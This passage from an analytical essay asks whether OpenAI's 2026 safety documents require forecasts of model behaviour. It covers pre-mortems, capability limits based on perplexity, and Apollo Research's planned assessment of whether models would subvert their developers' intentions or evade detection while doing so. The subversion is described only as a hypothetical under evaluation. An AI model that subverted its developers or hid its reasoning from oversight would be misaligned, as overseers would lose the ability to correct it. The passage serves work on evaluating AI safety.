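In the opening of its post, OpenAI asks for evidence-based arguments about risk and does not mention forecasts of behaviour. The two press reports don't mention them either. The closest items in Mowshowitz's list of highlights are an analysis of earlier runs and "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why. This could produce a good list of outcomes, but normally without probabilities or a score. Mowshowitz lists no requirement to state expected behaviour, although he notes that the full post expands on many of the items.

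OpenAI's other 2026 documents describe checks on models and safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. In September, OpenAI said it had required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, calls for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Staff could supply test evidence at each of these points without having predicted any of the results. Other developers may have different rules.

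A later proposal would require forecasts of capability, at least indirectly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the average surprisal is b bits per token, the perplexity is 2ᵇ, so a model that averages three bits is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

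To know that a model is about to pass a limit, a developer has to predict its perplexity, much as OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. Such a forecast would not describe the model's behaviour. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

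Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. Such a limit would be a numerical forecast of a rare event, and forecasts of rare events are the hardest to score.

One of OpenAI's outside assessments comes closer to a forecast that someone could score. In November 2026, the company signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess:

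- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI published these claims before Apollo's assessment, and any of them could turn out to be false. The claims don't include probabilities, but OpenAI's staff and outside researchers could assign their own probabilities before Apollo reports. The form would need a "not assessed" option as well as true and false, because Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess.
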